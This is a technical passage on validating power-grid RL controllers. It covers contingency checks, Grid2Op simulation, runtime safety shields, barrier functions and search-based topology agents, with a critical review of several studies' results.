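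A fixed limit can block helpful actions when the grid already exceeds it. Suppose a direct line has failed and the other is loaded to 107 per cent. Moving 10 MW to B would reduce this to 103 per cent, but a check with a threshold of 1.0 would block the action and leave the line at 107 per cent. A better rule in this case is to pass an action that reduces existing violations and creates no new ones. Westerbeck and colleagues treat line limits as soft for a similar reason, since planners can handle the remaining overloads later through redispatch. On their second grid, the best topology reduced the total overload from 2,637 MW to 905 MW.

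Voltage at each node and unserved demand need their own tests. If an action disconnects the load at C, the flow on every line in the example falls to zero, and the action passes the loading test with the best possible score. The program should therefore add up the unserved demand in megawatts and fail the action unless an operator has chosen to cut off customers.

Islanding depends only on which elements connect to which, so the program can test for it before solving any power flow. Westerbeck and colleagues use Tarjan's bridge-finding algorithm, a standard method that finds every bridge, meaning a line whose loss would split the network in two. They exclude topologies that contain an island, or that would contain one after any contingency on the list. In the three-node grid, opening A–B makes B–C a bridge. If the plant at B is running, losing B–C would then disconnect it.

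### The contingency list and the ratings after a fault

*Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) points out that testing the loss of each line in a grid with L lines takes L + 1 power flows, including one for the intact grid. Lerousseau left this N-1 test out of the first L2RPN software because of the extra computation. That computation is no longer much of an obstacle for a single check on a research grid. At the AC speed that Titz and colleagues measured on the 118-node test grid, simulating its 177 outages takes about a twentieth of a second. But running the test at each of ten million training steps would keep one core busy for more than five days.

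Operators' lists include more than single lines. Westerbeck and colleagues also include generators, transformers and pylon failures, which can take out several lines at once. They handle busbar failures separately. One of the two operators requires that a new topology not worsen the consequences of a busbar failure, while the tool currently leaves these failures out for the other. When a generator is on the list, the model must also specify which other plants replace its power, because their location affects the flows.

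Papers on contingency analysis often leave out any line whose loss would split the grid. Rahman and Kekatos call these lines critical and exclude them from their method, and Titz and colleagues omit them from their speed tests. This is reasonable for comparing solvers, but a check must not count a skipped contingency as a pass. The program has to work out which loads and generators would be on each side of the split, and whether either side would lose its supply.

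The limits that apply after a fault depend on what the operators plan to do about it. Rahman and Kekatos distinguish preventive contingency analysis, in which the grid has to stay secure after a fault without any adjustment, from corrective analysis, which provides a plan for each fault and assumes that operators have time to carry it out. A preventive test suits permanent ratings, which limit the current a line can carry indefinitely. Because metal takes time to heat up, a line may also have a higher short-term rating that applies for a set number of minutes, which a corrective test can use.

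Suppose each line in the three-node example can carry 110 MW for 15 minutes. The surviving direct line would carry 107 MW after the fault, so doing nothing beforehand passes the check if someone can move at least 20 MW to B within those 15 minutes. This saves the cost of redispatch on days when no line fails. Because the pass depends on the corrective action, the check has to simulate that action too. If plants can shift 10 MW every five minutes, moving 20 MW takes ten minutes, which leaves operators five minutes to notice the fault and decide.

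A program can save time by starting with the contingencies most likely to cause a failure. Westerbeck and colleagues use their DC results to pick the worst 20 for each candidate topology and run these in AC first. If the topology shows worse overloads, or the solver often fails to find a solution, they reject it without running the full list of 789. A topology that passes the first 20 still has to go through the full list. But the short run took almost as long per topology as the full one, because their software could not spread so few cases efficiently over several processor cores.

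Rahman and Kekatos speed up the AC calculation with machine learning. They train one model to predict the voltages of the intact grid and use the same model for outages. To represent an outage, the program keeps the lost line in the simulated grid but adds power at one end and removes the same amount at the other, so that the rest of the grid behaves as if the line were absent. The amount must equal the flow on the line, which changes with each adjustment, so the program repeats the calculation until the amount stops changing.

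In the three-node grid, for example, each direct line carries two-fifths of whatever A sends to C when all lines are in place, which is 64 MW out of 160 MW. Adding 64 MW at A and removing it at C raises the flow on each direct line to 0.4 × 224 = 89.6 MW. Repeating the step with 89.6 MW gives 99.8 MW, then 103.9 MW, and the sequence approaches 106.7 MW, the flow that the direct calculation found for the surviving line.

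On a synthetic model of Texas with 6,717 nodes, the method converged for every line outage that did not split the grid. It was substantially faster than a standard AC solver and more accurate than DC power flow. Using it as the final check would mean relying on one trained model to check another, and both may be unreliable in conditions outside their training data. To guard against this, the program can put the predicted voltages back into the power flow equations and check whether the power balances at every node, which takes much less work than solving the equations. If it doesn't balance, the program can run an ordinary solver for that contingency.

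### The verdict and the log

An action passes if it meets every criterion for the intact grid and for each contingency. The next section covers what happens when an action fails, which is a separate design decision.

So that the check can be repeated later, the log should record the proposed action, the state estimate and forecast with their times, the versions of the grid model and contingency list, the solver settings and the thresholds. It should also record the highest loading, the line and contingency that produced it, and the reason for any failure. With only "failed" in the log, an engineer would struggle to tell whether the policy is proposing bad actions or the solver is having trouble. Westerbeck and colleagues recorded the reason for each rejection, which let them see that disagreement between DC and AC was a major problem in their tool.

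### Grid2Op's simulate function

In Grid2Op, one call to `simulate` carries out steps 2 to 4 and supplies most of the numbers for step 5. The policy passes an action to the function, which applies it to a forecast of the grid, usually for five minutes ahead. According to Grid2Op's *Observation* documentation, the function returns the same four things as a real step: the predicted observation, the reward, whether the episode would end, and further details such as whether the action was illegal.

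The function uses the present topology and the forecast of generation and demand. The true values for the next step are hidden from the policy, and so are faults. *Learning to run a power network with trust* explains that agents can validate an action by simulation, as a human operator would, but cannot anticipate contingencies. The simulation may therefore show a maximum loading of 0.8 for an action, and the policy may still lose a line to the opponent at the next step.

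The prediction can be wrong even when the forecast is perfect. Grid2Op lets `simulate` use a different power-flow solver from the one that produces the "real" grid, to reflect that no model captures reality completely. The solver's starting point can also differ, which matters more on larger grids.

The real step and the simulation also treat generators slightly differently. Suppose a plant can ramp up by at most 5 MW per step and its schedule already includes an increase of 2 MW. If the policy requests 5 MW of redispatch, the real step applies only 3 MW. Simulating the same request on the state after that step applies all 5 MW, because the calculation has no previous step to compare with.

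The check has to read the predicted line loadings rather than rely only on the end-of-episode flag. The default rules allow a moderate overload for two steps, so an action that leaves a line at ρ = 1.3 may not trigger a "game over", and a program that checks only the flag would pass it.

Some Grid2Op environments provide forecasts for several steps ahead, which can be used in two ways. Chained calls simulate one interval after another, each starting from the previous result. A single call with `time_step=3` solves one power flow using the forecast for 15 minutes ahead. The single call takes less computation, but it skips the time in between, so it cannot show that a line would have tripped after ten minutes.

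A call to `simulate` amounts to an N-0 check. For N-1, Grid2Op has a separate class, `Simulator`. A short example in its documentation applies the chosen action, disconnects each line in turn, and flags the action if any loading exceeds 1 or the solver finds no solution. `Simulator` does not disconnect overloaded lines automatically, which helps here because the overload stays visible in the result. It also ignores waiting times between actions and battery energy use. The example covers only the loss of lines and tests only line loading, so a full check must also cover generator outages, voltages and unserved demand.

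### Steady-state and dynamic simulation

Everything so far describes the state the grid settles into after an action or a fault, assuming it does settle. Losing a line disturbs the generators, whose heavy rotors start to swing against one another. Usually the swings die out within seconds, but sometimes they grow until protection equipment disconnects the plants. Power flow equations don't include time, so they give the same final state in both cases.

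The check detects only some voltage collapses. When a line carries more current, it absorbs more reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and many loads and regulators respond in ways that raise the current again. If this process has no stable end point, the AC solver may find no solution, in which case the action fails the check. But the solver can also find an acceptable solution that the real grid never reaches, for instance because several generators hit their reactive power limits or disconnect first.

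The steady-state result also leaves out how quickly protection acts. In the three-node example, the surviving direct line is at 107 per cent after a fault. If its relay takes 15 minutes to trip the line, operators have a chance to move generation to B. If the relay trips it within seconds, all 160 MW shift to the route through B, whose lines have a limit of 100 MW, and C soon loses its supply. The steady-state result is 107 per cent in either case, so an engineer has to add the relay settings to the check separately, for instance by choosing a short-term rating that the relay will allow.

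Dynamic simulation calculates how the grid moves from one state to the next. It works in small time steps, solving differential equations for the generators, their voltage and speed controls, the inverters and sometimes the relays. An engineer can then see whether oscillations die out, how low the voltage falls before it recovers, and which device trips first.

Dynamic simulation takes far more computation. A simulation of 20 seconds in steps of 10 milliseconds has 2,000 steps. If each step took as long as one iteration of an AC power flow, then at the speed Titz and colleagues measured for the British model, one contingency would take about 6.5 seconds, and the list of 2,083 would take almost four hours on a single core. This is a rough estimate, and using many cores in parallel would shorten the time considerably. Dynamic simulation also needs accurate models of each plant's controls and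 protection, which are harder to obtain than the reactance and limit of a line.

Westerbeck and colleagues decided that a full set of checks would take too much computation, so their tool omits dynamic stability and short-circuit currents, which a topology change can raise beyond what the circuit breakers can interrupt. Operators run these studies themselves if they think it necessary. In Germany the manual search for topology actions takes around 45 minutes, and in Belgium operators aim for less than 30. The tool therefore has to finish within 15 minutes to leave people time for the extra studies and their own review.

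A controller that acts every five minutes leaves no time for dynamic studies before each action. One option is to run them in advance and restrict the policy to topologies that engineers have already examined. The steady-state check then runs on each proposal, but the dynamic results apply only while grid conditions resemble those studied. A topology that was stable with many conventional plants running may not be stable on a windy night when most of them are off.

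## Blocking an unsafe action and choosing a replacement

A shield is software that sits between the policy and the grid. It simulates each action the policy proposes to check that it is safe, and executes the action if it passes. If the action fails, the shield executes a replacement, which may be to do nothing.

### The rule and the replacement

Let s be the present state of the grid, ã the action that the policy proposes, and f(s, a) the state that the grid model predicts after an action a. The actions that pass the check form a set:

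A_safe(s) = all actions a for which the highest line loading in f(s, a) is at most ρ_max

The shield executes ã if it belongs to A_safe(s), and otherwise executes P(s, ã), where P is the replacement rule. This notation follows *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, an April 2026 preprint by Gitesh Malik of Delhi Technological University. A fuller check would add voltages, contingencies and unserved demand to the definition of A_safe without changing the shield's decision rule.

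The simplest replacement rule ignores the proposal and always executes the same fallback action, usually "do nothing". Another rule looks for the passing action nearest to the proposal. For continuous controls such as redispatch, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give the usual formula:

choose the passing action u′ that minimises ½‖u′ − u‖²

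Here u is the proposal, and ‖u′ − u‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all the controls. Suppose the policy in the three-node example proposes moving 10 MW of generation to B. That fails N-1, and the nearest passing action is to move 20 MW, which would leave the surviving direct line exactly at its limit. A replacement chosen this way always lies at the edge of what the check allows, so any safety margin has to be included in the threshold.

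There is no natural measure of distance between two switching actions. Malik counts how many controls differ between the proposed action and each possible replacement, and picks the one with the fewest differences among those that pass the simulation check. The count doesn't reflect how much each control changes. If the policy proposes moving 10 MW, then moving 20 MW and moving 90 MW each count as one difference, although moving 90 MW disrupts far more generation. Two topologies that differ by a single switch can also produce very different power flows. Each candidate needs its own simulation, so Malik describes searching only a small list prepared in advance.

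### Where shielding comes from

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the shield to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in running software. They describe placing the shield either before or after the policy. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the policy choose first and corrects the choice only if it is unsafe.

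A preemptive shield must check every action before the policy chooses one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in small maze-like worlds by computing the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A power grid has far too many states to compute this in advance, and simulating every switching action at every step would take too long. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy proposes and needs no further checks if that action passes. It also works with a policy that has already finished training.

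In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the policy can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action that is not on the list. Their method guarantees that a safe action exists, but a grid simulator's `simulate` function does not.

### The condition for a guarantee

A check that looks one step ahead can pass an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and nothing flows out. A check of the next second predicts 97 litres and allows the valve to open, but the tank overflows before the valve can close. Their shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more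 than 93 litres. Grid rules that make a controller wait before switching the same element again can cause the same problem.

To rule such traps out, the designer needs a set W of permitted states with two properties:

1. Every state in W is within the limits.
2. For every state in W, there is at least one available action that leads to another state in W, whatever disturbance occurs.

If the grid starts in W and the shield allows only the actions described in property 2, the grid stays in W. Alshiekh and colleagues call W the winning region because they compute it by solving a game against an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbance. The standard method starts with every state within the limits and deletes those from which no action is certain to reach a remaining state, repeating this until there is nothing left to delete.

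The three-node grid shows how a state can pass the check and still fall outside W. If D is the demand at C and S is the generation moved to B, both in megawatts, the grid passes N-1 when S is at least 2D − 300. With D = 148 and S = 0 it passes, since losing one direct line would put 98.7 MW on the other. If demand can rise by up to 8 MW in five minutes and the plants can shift only 10 MW in that time, demand could reach 156 MW. The grid would then need 12 MW at B to pass N-1, but the controller could have moved only 10 MW there.

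In each interval of fast growth, the requirement rises by 16 MW and the plants add only 10 MW, so the controller falls 6 MW further behind. To get through three such intervals, it needs an 18 MW head start, which means having 14 MW at B when demand is 148 MW. No head start would be enough if demand could rise like this indefinitely, so the designer has to set a limit on the disturbances, and the guarantee covers only those within it. Faults need a limit too, because if the list of disturbances includes the loss of a line, W must also contain the state of the grid after the loss, and no grid can withstand unlimited losses.

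Computing W exactly is infeasible for a realistic grid. Even a coarse model of the water tank gave a game with 602 states, and the small test grid mentioned earlier has more than 23 million topologies, each with a continuous range of demand and generation. Simplified models can help if they include everything the real system might do. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) instead builds a shield from a probabilistic version of W. It is more practical to prepare a backup plan, such as a fixed sequence of redispatch, and pass a proposed action only if simulation shows that the plan would still work from the resulting state. The guarantee holds only for the model and disturbances that the engineer simulated.

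### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a related method for quantities that change smoothly. They define a function h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and require every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains of it. A function h for which some available command always satisfies this inequality is a control barrier function. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) applies the method to grid frequency.

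If the frequency may deviate by up to 0.5 hertz, a natural choice is h = 0.5² − d², where d is the present deviation. With α = 1 per second, the deviation may grow by at most 0.27 hertz per second when it is 0.3 hertz, by at most 0.11 hertz per second when it is 0.4 hertz, and not at all when it is 0.5 hertz.

In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) use such functions to filter the commands of existing controllers. At each moment, their filter looks for the smallest change to the command that satisfies the inequality. They also calculate offline an outer boundary around all the states that the filtered system could reach under a stated range of disturbances. This lets them certify that frequency and voltage stay within their limits under those disturbances on two standard test systems, one with 39 nodes.

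The barrier-function analysis covers only smooth operation between switching events. A barrier function can therefore limit how quickly a generator's output changes, but it does not directly apply to splitting a substation, which changes the network equations all at once. For topology actions such as this, a shield has to rely on simulation or on a search over discrete states.

### "Do nothing" on an overloaded line

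"Do nothing" is a common fallback because it requires no search and is usually harmless when the grid is well within its limits. But if a line is already overloaded, doing nothing does not satisfy the second property of W, because there may be no time to wait.

When one direct line in the three-node grid has failed and the other is carrying 107 MW, a shield with a fixed limit blocks the 10 MW move that would reduce that load to 103 MW. If the shield does nothing instead, it blocks the move again five minutes later, and this repeats until Grid2Op's default rules disconnect the line and C loses its supply. The shield would have caused this blackout, because without it the policy would have brought the line down to 103 MW after five minutes and 100 MW after ten.

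So the check must also test the fallback. When no action passes, including the fallback, the shield needs a different goal, such as choosing the action with the lowest predicted maximum loading among those that keep every customer supplied. Markgraf and colleagues define the formula for the nearest passing action only for states with at least one safe action, so it does not apply here. Engineers can also prepare emergency redispatch in advance, with cutting off customers as the last resort. Either way, the software should alert an operator that no action passed, since the operator could miss the emergency if it were logged as an ordinary blocked proposal.

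### Malik's test of a shield on Grid2Op

Malik's preprint directly measures a shield on simulated transmission grids. In its full controller, a learned policy picks an abstract action, and a lower layer simulates one step ahead and blocks the action if it would overload a line. The policies trained on the 14-substation grid. Each test episode lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours of grid time. The first three rows below give averages over 20 episodes with forced line outages, and the other rows come from a larger grid that the policies had not trained on.

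| Grid | Policy | Steps survived | Mean peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, forced outages | Plain RL | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 substations, forced outages | RL with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 substations, forced outages | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain RL | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
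| Larger grid | Two-level policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, adding the shield to plain RL tripled survival. This is a large effect, though 20 episodes are too few to establish how often rare failures occur. But Malik makes a stronger claim, that safety is a "runtime invariant" independent of the policy's quality. An invariant must hold at every step of every run, but mean peak loading with the shield on was still 1.14, so a line exceeded its limit in at least some episodes. The average survival of 158 steps also means that some episodes ended early.

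A further test, without forced outages, contradicts the claim that the policy's quality does not matter. With the shield, random actions lasted 102 steps on average, while the trained policy lasted 188. The shield can ensure only that no proposed action goes ahead if the simulation predicts an overload. This rule does not cover an outage one step later, or a fallback action that leaves an overload in place.

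The shield also explains little of the two-level controller's perfect survival. It blocked 0.25 actions per episode, or five in 20 episodes, so it never intervened in at least 15 of them. The policy itself must account for most of the survival, but the stress test did not include a two-level policy without a shield to confirm this. The test on the larger grid was too easy to show whether the shield helped, because every policy survived all 200 steps and the full controller's peak loading was only 0.01 lower than that of plain RL.

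The preprint also describes its shield inconsistently. In the main text, the shield searches for the nearest action that passes, the limit is typically 1.0, and the possible actions include redispatch and line reconnection. According to the appendix, the policy could only disconnect a single line or do nothing, the limit was 0.98, and the shield replaced every blocked action with "do nothing". If the appendix describes the actual experiments, the results provide no evidence about nearest-action replacement. The controller also could not reconnect lines after an outage and could only take more out of service. A policy that mostly did nothing might have scored well under those conditions, but Malik reports no do-nothing baseline.

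The preprint overstates the size of its larger grid. Malik gives the grid 118 buses but only 59 lines and 37 loads. Those line and load counts match the 36-substation grid that both Marchesini et al. and Zhou et al. describe, while the 118-substation grid has 186 lines. The published text also still contains a drafting note about replacing two figures, which suggests that nobody checked it closely before release.

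*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a similar filter for electric vehicles. The filter simulates candidate steering commands a short time ahead and, among those that pass, applies the one closest to the policy's choice. It made almost no difference to tracking in normal runs. When the vehicle started up to 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. The paper therefore presents it as a practical filter, not a formal safety certificate.

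### What a high blocking rate means

In Malik's stress test, the shield blocked 23.6 actions in 158 steps, or about one step in seven. Malik interprets frequent blocking as a sign that the policy and the constraints are poorly matched, but an overly strict check can also cause it, as can a grid on which no available action would pass.

Engineers can tell these cases apart by replaying each blocked proposal with the demand and generation that actually occurred:

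- If most blocked proposals would have stayed within the limits, the check is too strict. The margin may be too wide, the forecast may be biased, or the solver may be failing on harmless cases.
- If most would have broken a limit while the fallback would not, the policy is proposing bad actions and needs more training.
- If the fallback would usually have broken a limit too, the controller needs more options, or it needs to act earlier.

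The third case can greatly inflate the count, because one persistent overload may cause a block at every step until it clears, so it helps to count separate incidents as well as blocked steps. The rate should also divide by the number of actions proposed, excluding steps where the policy proposed no action. Otherwise a policy that rarely acts will seem well matched to its limits.

Blocking a good action may force the operator to pay for redispatch instead of using a cheap topology change, or leave a line more heavily loaded than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues aim for minimum interference, which means blocking an action only if some disturbance allowed by the model could later force a violation. But the more disturbances the model allows, the more actions the shield has to block. In the three-node example, protecting against an 8 MW rise in demand rules out doing nothing at 148 MW, although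 on most days demand might rise by only 2 MW. A shield that guarantees safety against a wide range of events will intervene often unless the policy learns to keep well away from the limits.

### Training with the shield on or off

A designer can add the shield to a finished policy or keep it active during training. Adding it afterwards is simpler, but the policy has not trained with its actions being replaced, and a replacement may put the grid in a state unlike any in that training. *FAITH* (2026), a study of safety filters for high-dimensional systems such as robots, found that policies trained without their filter earned less reward and tended to propose more unsafe actions than those trained with it.

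Training with the shield also has a drawback, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the three-node grid, the shield changes proposals to move 5 MW and 15 MW to the same 20 MW action. Both earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that 15 MW was closer to the replacement. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty of w‖u − u′‖² from the reward, where u′ is the replacement. With w = 0.01, the penalty is 2.25 for the 5 MW proposal and 0.25 for the 15 MW proposal, which pushes the policy towards actions that need no correction. Markgraf and colleagues tested two algorithms. For one of them, the penalty clearly improved results on two balancing tasks and slightly improved them on a building-energy task, but slightly worsened them on a navigation task whose best route ran close to the obstacles.

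Some methods also compute how the replacement would change if the proposal changed slightly, and pass that information back to the policy. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, this took 3 to 12 times as long. It also requires a smooth replacement rule, which a search over switching actions does not provide. To train their competition agent without needing a smooth rule, Zhou and colleagues created many variants of the policy by adding random noise to its weights, ran each variant for an episode with the simulation filter active, and moved the weights towards those of the best-scoring variants.

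The clearest comparison between training with a safety layer and adding one afterwards comes from a simulated quadrotor in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training with the layer reduced tracking errors by 41 to 45 per cent. Both versions were safe in every episode, so training with the layer improved performance but not safety. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a safety layer that is active during training need not limit the policy's eventual performance if it is permissive enough.

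The evidence from power grids is thinner. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, trained controllers for batteries and flexible demand in five buildings on a 33-node distribution network, the lower-voltage kind that supplies customers directly. A safety layer predicted voltages with a linear model and made the smallest change to the controllers' actions that kept the predictions within limits. In a test week, the controllers with this layer had no voltage violations, while two methods trained only with penalties had one and three. The controllers with the safety layer also came closest to the best possible financial result, falling 12 per cent short, compared with 15 and 16 per cent for the other two methods.

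The test lasted only one week, and the penalty methods were at a disadvantage. Their penalty was €1 per unit of voltage excess, measured as a fraction of the design value, so exceeding the limit by one per cent of that value for one step cost only a cent or two. Mylonas and colleagues also did not test these methods with the safety layer added after training, so it is unclear whether that would have worked as well.

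Malik's preprint also leaves this open, since it describes the shield as a safeguard that operates only during execution. RL2Grid's idle rule also lets software decide some steps during training. It helped single policies but held back those that shared a grid, probably because they got too little practice. A shield that blocks most proposals could have the same effect. Training the same policy once with the shield and once without it, then running both versions with the shield on, would settle the question for transmission grids. *RL2Grid*, its follow-up and the work by Malik, Zhou and Mylonas all lack this comparison.

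*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) relies on a training penalty for actions whose predicted safety cost exceeds a threshold. Like the Lagrangian method, the penalty limits the cost only on average and does not replace a shield.

A policy trained with a shield still needs one after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if an unsafe proposal earns the reward of its safe replacement, training does not discourage the policy from making it. Even penalizing such proposals does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid them. The quadrotor study also found that its policy had not learned to stay within the safety limit on its own, so the study's guarantee applies only while the safety layer is on.

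## Simulating many candidates and planning ahead

A shield simulates the action that the policy proposes, then accepts or replaces it. The same simulator can also compare many actions before the controller chooses one. In this design, a learned model ranks the possible actions, the simulator predicts the results of the top-ranked ones, and the controller executes the action with the best predicted result. The final choice then depends on a power-flow calculation, and learning mainly helps by shortening the search.

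### Simulating a shortlist

A network is much better at including a good action among its top few choices than at ranking it first. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate a rule-based agent that simulates up to 208 topology actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading. The network's first choice matched the agent's about 37 per cent of the time, but its top 20 included the agent's choice 92 per cent of the time. Simulating only those 20 would usually find the same action with about a tenth of the power-flow calculations.

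The designer also has to decide which result to rank by. Suppose splitting one substation gives a highest loading of 70 per cent, rising to 130 per cent after the worst single outage, while splitting another gives 85 and 98 per cent. An N-0 ranking picks the first split and an N-1 ranking picks the second. The N-1 rule is:

choose the action a that minimises the maximum, over all lines l, of ρ_max(a, l)

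Here ρ_max(a, l) is the highest loading anywhere on the grid after action a and the loss of line l.

The graph-network agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* applies this rule on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition. Its network represents generators, loads and line ends as connected nodes, and it learned by imitation rather than RL. Whenever a line exceeded 90 per cent loading, a greedy expert program simulated all 2,030 available actions, and the network learned to favour every action that worked well. If three actions gave maximum loadings of 85, 86 and 95 per cent, their training targets would be about 73, 27 and 0 per cent. Ordinary imitation would set the targets to 100, 0 and 0 per cent, treating the second action as no better than the third.

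The basic agent stops at the first action that meets its 90 per cent threshold with all lines in service (N-0). The N-1 version simulates the top ten actions, both at N-0 and after each single line loss, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If all ten leave an overload after some outage, it picks the one with the lowest N-0 loading.

The team tested the agents on 52 week-long scenarios with 20 random seeds. In the competition's scoring, doing nothing earns 0, completing every scenario earns 80, and low costs can raise the score to 100.

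| Agent | Mean score | Median survival, out of 2,016 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Graph network, basic version | 43.84 | 1,293 |
| Graph network, N-1 version | 44.43 | 1,299 |

The N-1 step added 0.59 points to the mean score and half an hour to median survival. The standard deviation of scores between seeds was more than 3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The team tested the N-1 version for significance against several other agents, but not against the same agent without the N-1 step. However, N-1 security improves the score only when a line fails, while a real operator needs it all the time.

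The team left one line out of the contingency list because losing it starts a cascade whatever the agent does. Including it would make all ten candidates fail every time, so leaving it out makes sense for ranking, but an operator would still need to know about the risk. The fallback ignores the N-1 results, so it ranks an action with loadings of 78 per cent at N-0 and 150 per cent at N-1 above one with 80 and 101 per cent. Keeping the N-1 ranking would be safer unless the grid is already overloaded.

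The greedy expert simulated every action and always took the one with the lowest predicted loading at the next step, yet it scored about six points less than the network that learned from it. The team suggests that choosing this way can relieve an immediate overload but lead to unstable topologies later.

### Searching over sequences

Looking several steps ahead can avoid some of these mistakes. It can also find remedies that need more than one action, such as the two splits in the previous operational planning example, which helped only in combination. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. With 208 actions available at each step, there are about 1.9 billion sequences of four. Following only the five most promising actions at each step leaves 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 states to simulate.

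The winner of the 2021 L2RPN competition used a neural network to quickly predict how actions would change the spare capacity on the lines. The agent used these predictions to explore combinations of actions over up to four steps, or 20 minutes, and ran the best sequences through the simulator. Its plans did not explicitly account for uncertainty during those 20 minutes. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust*, the winner and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The runner-up did not plan ahead, and used rules and simulation to choose from a curated database of actions.

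Each agent failed eight scenarios. Seven of these were the same for both agents, and all seven fell between November and February. The winner scored better on operating cost (59.8 points against 54.7), leaving aside the alarms that the competition also scored. It also took fewer actions per week and used little more than a third of the runner-up's computing time. In one January week, the runner-up made a long series of changes, moved far from the normal topology and failed on the third day. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and failed only about an hour and a half before the end of the week. These differences favour the winner's design, but it completed no more weeks than the runner-up. The two agents also differed in too many ways to credit planning alone, and both used actions that the 2020 winner had learned.

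Later agents borrowed their search from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. The search builds a tree whose root is the present state of the grid. Each branch is an action and leads to the state that the simulator predicts. Meppelink (2023), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Approach for Network Topology Control*, a master's thesis, describes a version that follows the action with the highest value of

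U(s, a) = P(s, a) × √(total visits to all actions from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability that the network gives action a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the search has tried one action, with P = 0.5, eight times and another, with P = 0.2, once. Their values are 0.5 × 3/9 ≈ 0.17 and 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.30, so the search tries the second action next. It therefore favours actions with a high probability but still tries the others.

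Meppelink counts a state as safe if the grid can run for ten steps from it without another action, and ends the search after finding ten such states. The controller takes the first action on the path to the safe state that lasts longest. If the search finds no safe state, the controller heads for the state furthest ahead in time. This can favour a bad path because the search explored it more deeply, so a safeguard switches to another path if that path has a clearly lower loading one step earlier. The thesis reports better performance than a brute-force baseline. However, the safety test covers only loading on the predicted path and does not include an N-1 test.

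An AlphaZero-type agent also trains its network on the actions that the search selects. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent of this kind that won the 2022 competition. When a line is overloaded, the agent simulates a topology action and an optimised redispatch, and executes whichever lowers the maximum loading more. If neither clears the overload, it pairs each of its top five topology actions with a redispatch optimised for that action, and chooses among the combinations.

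The agent had a survival rate of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and needed 60 per cent less redispatch. This is good evidence for combining topology actions with redispatch. It doesn't show how much RL and the simulator each contributed, because the comparison agent took no topology actions.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, a follow-up by the same team, tested different balances between topology actions and redispatch on about 245 congested days without line attacks. Redispatch alone left 0.68 per cent of the original congestion, and topology actions alone left 5.2 per cent. An even balance left 0.39 per cent and used about a fifth as much redispatch as the redispatch-only plan.

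*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) uses historical data from TenneT, a European transmission operator, instead of competition grids. Its agents propose a topology for each hour of the next day, drawing on about 100,000 prepared topologies. A planning program then looks for the best day plan with one topology change, the best with two, and so on, so that operators can weigh lower loading against extra switching. This takes four to seven minutes.

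The team tested the method on 181 days that came after the training period. On more than 75 per cent of them, at least one plan kept every line within its limit under N-1, a higher share than a set of expert topologies achieved. But all the calculations used DC power flow, so some of these plans might fail an AC check. The expert topologies also stayed the same all day, and the study did not test a search program without a learned policy. Work on the AlphaZero approach continues, for instance in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

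### Search without a learned policy

The optimiser that Westerbeck and colleagues published in May 2026 uses no RL. On the larger of its two test grids, it can split up to three substations and disconnect up to two lines. With 168,596 substation arrangements and 318 lines to choose from, this gives about 10¹⁹ combinations.

An evolutionary algorithm searches these combinations. It starts from the unchanged grid, makes random changes to existing candidates or combines two of them, scores the results with a DC solver and keeps the better ones. The score depends mainly on the total overload after contingencies. The program also sorts candidates into 552 groups by how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many elements they move to another busbar. It compares candidates only within their group, so it can keep a simple remedy even if a complicated one scores slightly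 better.

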